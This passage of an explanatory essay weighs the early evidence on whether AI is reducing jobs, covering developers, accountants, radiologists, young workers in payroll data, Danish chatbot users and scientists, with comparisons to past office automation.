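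Independent data show no collapse in software development jobs. Lemire's *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) finds that software developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. However, the 2025 figures predate the period Anthropic describes, and an average can hide differences between experienced and new developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that listings for software jobs rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related positions, while employment among young developers fell 20%.

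AI's effect on software developers looks most like office automation's effect on bookkeepers. AI has taken over writing out the code, and the developers who remain decide what the program should do and find out why it doesn't do it. Bookkeeping also kept its experienced staff while the narrow jobs around it, such as running posting machines, disappeared. But for decades bookkeeping software left people to handle the exceptions, whereas the AI that writes code can also test and correct it.

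### Accountants and radiologists

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) studied how accountants use generative AI, using a survey of 277 accountants and records from 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. They had moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms that used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail.

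If AI caused the whole 55% difference and firms gained no clients, they could do the same work with about 35% fewer accountants. The study did not observe such a cut, and accountants who took up AI early may already have been more productive. It does document the bookkeeper's pattern, in which people spend less time recording and more time checking and advising. This shift in time was small relative to the extra clients, so most of the gain, if real, came from doing the same kinds of work faster.

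The best-known failed forecast of AI's effect on jobs was about radiologists, the doctors who diagnose from scans. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read scans better within five years. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015.

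One study she cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors and overseeing scans. Secretaries likewise spent only part of the day typing, but radiologists have fared much better. Hospitals order more scans every year, and in most cases a doctor still has to sign the report. Many of the AI tools on sale by 2025 detected only a few conditions each, so radiologists' experience so far is weaker evidence of how systems that can read any scan would affect them.

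### A widening gap among young workers

The most influential evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records of individual workers from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. It ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could help with or do, and compares workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

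Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

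A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

So roughly half of the gap is growth that other jobs had and the exposed jobs missed. Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Telephone companies likewise almost stopped hiring beginners after switching to dial, and Cabot Bank shrank its exceptions department by leaving vacancies unfilled.

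The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The researchers also found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge that comes with practice. This fits Autor and Thompson's expectation that AI would take the expert part of a beginner's job and the easy part of a senior's.

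Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The November 2025 version reported a 16% decline after accounting for changes at each worker's firm. With newer data, such estimates still show a decline but depend more on the exact method.

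SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Tucker, of the US Census Bureau, that found a drop in early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. These findings don't settle the cause, and some of the trend may have started before the release.

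The ranking of occupations is a weakness. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026), a set of slides by one of the three researchers, lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. Court reporters turn speech into text, which the law has kept machines from doing in many courtrooms, while much of a mathematician's work is deciding which problem to attack and how. An exposure score groups the two together, much as Frey and Osborne's probabilities did with telephone operators and bookkeepers, so an average over exposed occupations may combine jobs heading in opposite directions.

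### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) identified which employers and workers had taken up AI, information missing from the payroll records. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, customer support specialists, software developers and office clerks. The late 2024 round had 25,000 respondents in 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

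One study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among people who adopted a technology with the change among similar people who did not. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But they had already earned about 9% more before ChatGPT existed, so the study found no effect of chatbots on earnings. Similarly, the accountants who used AI in Choi and Xie's study had 55% more clients, but they may have had more clients before they adopted it.

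Across all 11 occupations, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result held for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Employers who encouraged chatbot use did not cut total hours either. No single occupation showed a significant effect, though those estimates are much less precise.

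AI did change the work itself. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers had promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% of those whose employers had not. The new tasks included drafting with AI, checking its output and fitting it into office procedures. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their jobs. For these workers, the first two years of AI look like what secretaries experienced, as one task shrank and others took up the time.

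Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, most clearly into IT support and, to some extent, into office clerk jobs. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who changed occupation than for other employed Danes. People often change jobs for better pay, so part of this difference would have existed without chatbots. Still, newcomers were using AI to get into clerical work, even though Deming expects AI to eliminate those jobs.

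Denmark also had fewer young workers in several of the exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether employers who encouraged chatbots were responsible, and found that the share of early-career workers at those employers had changed by no more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so they could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, so employers' encouragement explains less than a quarter of the fall, and perhaps none.

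### Why the studies disagree

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's household survey to look at the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate did not increase either.

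| Study | Groups compared | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% gap in employment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | December 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent American graduates, older graduates, and young people without degrees | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |

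The American studies measure different things. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but the graduate is not unemployed. Similarly, after cities switched to dial telephones, most young women who would once have become operators found other work. So unemployment could stay steady even while AI closed some occupations to beginners.

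The Danish result conflicts more directly with the payroll evidence, and the dates explain part of the conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop at the end of 2024, so they would not show an effect that took hold in 2025. At the end of 2024, most workers were asking a chatbot questions, and few employers were handing whole jobs to AI agents. In the American data, the gap widened by four points after July 2025.

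The estimated effect of AI also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose ten firms all cut their hiring of beginners by 10% because their managers expect AI to do the work soon, but only five have introduced it. Comparing those five with the other five shows no effect, although expectations about AI caused the cut. Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations shows the whole cut. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would push their estimate toward zero. But if higher interest rates had caused the same cut, both comparisons would give the same results, even though AI played no part.

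Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked. This is a good argument against rates as the main cause, but a weaker one against a slow shift that began before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard cite *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026). The most reasonable reading is that AI has probably added to a decline in openings for beginners that something else started, though nobody has yet measured how much it added. The evidence for any effect on experienced workers' jobs is much weaker.

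The broad labor market figures are no more decisive. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. A week later, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that American job openings had risen from a low of 4% of all jobs in December 2025 to 4.6% in October, led by finance and professional services, which are highly exposed to AI. Hiring and layoff rates held steady, however, so the additional openings had not led to faster hiring. Employers may be advertising for experienced people they cannot find.

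### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

A survey of scientists gives an early view of how work shifts when AI speeds up one step of a job. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

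A hypothetical example shows why the saving may add so little. Suppose a project takes ten hours to plan and thirty to test. If AI cuts the planning to one hour, the project takes 31 hours instead of 40, and the scientist can finish 29% more projects. But she can now plan ten projects in the time one used to take, so unless she limits how many she plans, most of her ideas will be left waiting to be tested.

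Secretaries and bookkeepers kept their occupations because the remaining work was theirs to do. Scientists are in a similar position, since they run or supervise the tests. A longer queue of tests is also evidence of unmet demand, which would support jobs for technicians if someone paid for the extra testing. The survey doesn't show whether anyone will, because it records what scientists believe about their own time, and two of the three organizations behind it belong to a company that sells AI. AI can also work through the queue when the tests run on a computer, but experiments that need a laboratory or a patient take longer to automate.

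In most of these cases, checking has become a larger part of the job, as it once did for bookkeepers. Engineers review code, some Danish office workers check drafts, and accountants spend more time on quality.

### What four years of data cannot show

A study done four years after an earlier office machine appeared would usually have found no effect on jobs, or the opposite of the eventual effect. The number of telephone operators was still rising a decade after AT&T's first automatic exchange, as was the number of typists several years after IBM's tape typewriter and the number of bank tellers decades after the first cash machines.

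Four years may also be too short to detect a decline that is already happening. The number of American bookkeeping clerks fell about 1.3% a year between 2000 and 2025, or 5% over four years. The three official counts of bookkeepers for 1980 differ by as much as 8%, so someone who switched surveys halfway through a four-year period could have reported growth. If AI is now shrinking accounting or customer support at a similar speed, national statistics may not show it clearly until the 2030s.

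AI may change office work faster than earlier automation did. The dial took more than twenty years to reach 60% of Bell's telephones, while most Danish employers in the exposed occupations had introduced some chatbot policy, tool or training within two years of ChatGPT's release. Firms can use AI without rewiring a building, and the tools improve while economists are still collecting data on the previous ones. The Danish study and the 2025 counts of developers mostly cover AI that helped people with their tasks. They provide little evidence about agents that finish a task and report back, which employers began to use widely only later.

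The records also end too early to show what happens to the beginners who weren't hired. Workers who were 22 when ChatGPT appeared are now about 26. If employers have permanently cut back on hiring beginners, a shortage of experienced accountants and engineers will appear in the 2030s, when the people now reviewing AI's work start to retire. If AI can do the reviewing by then, employers may not notice the shortage.
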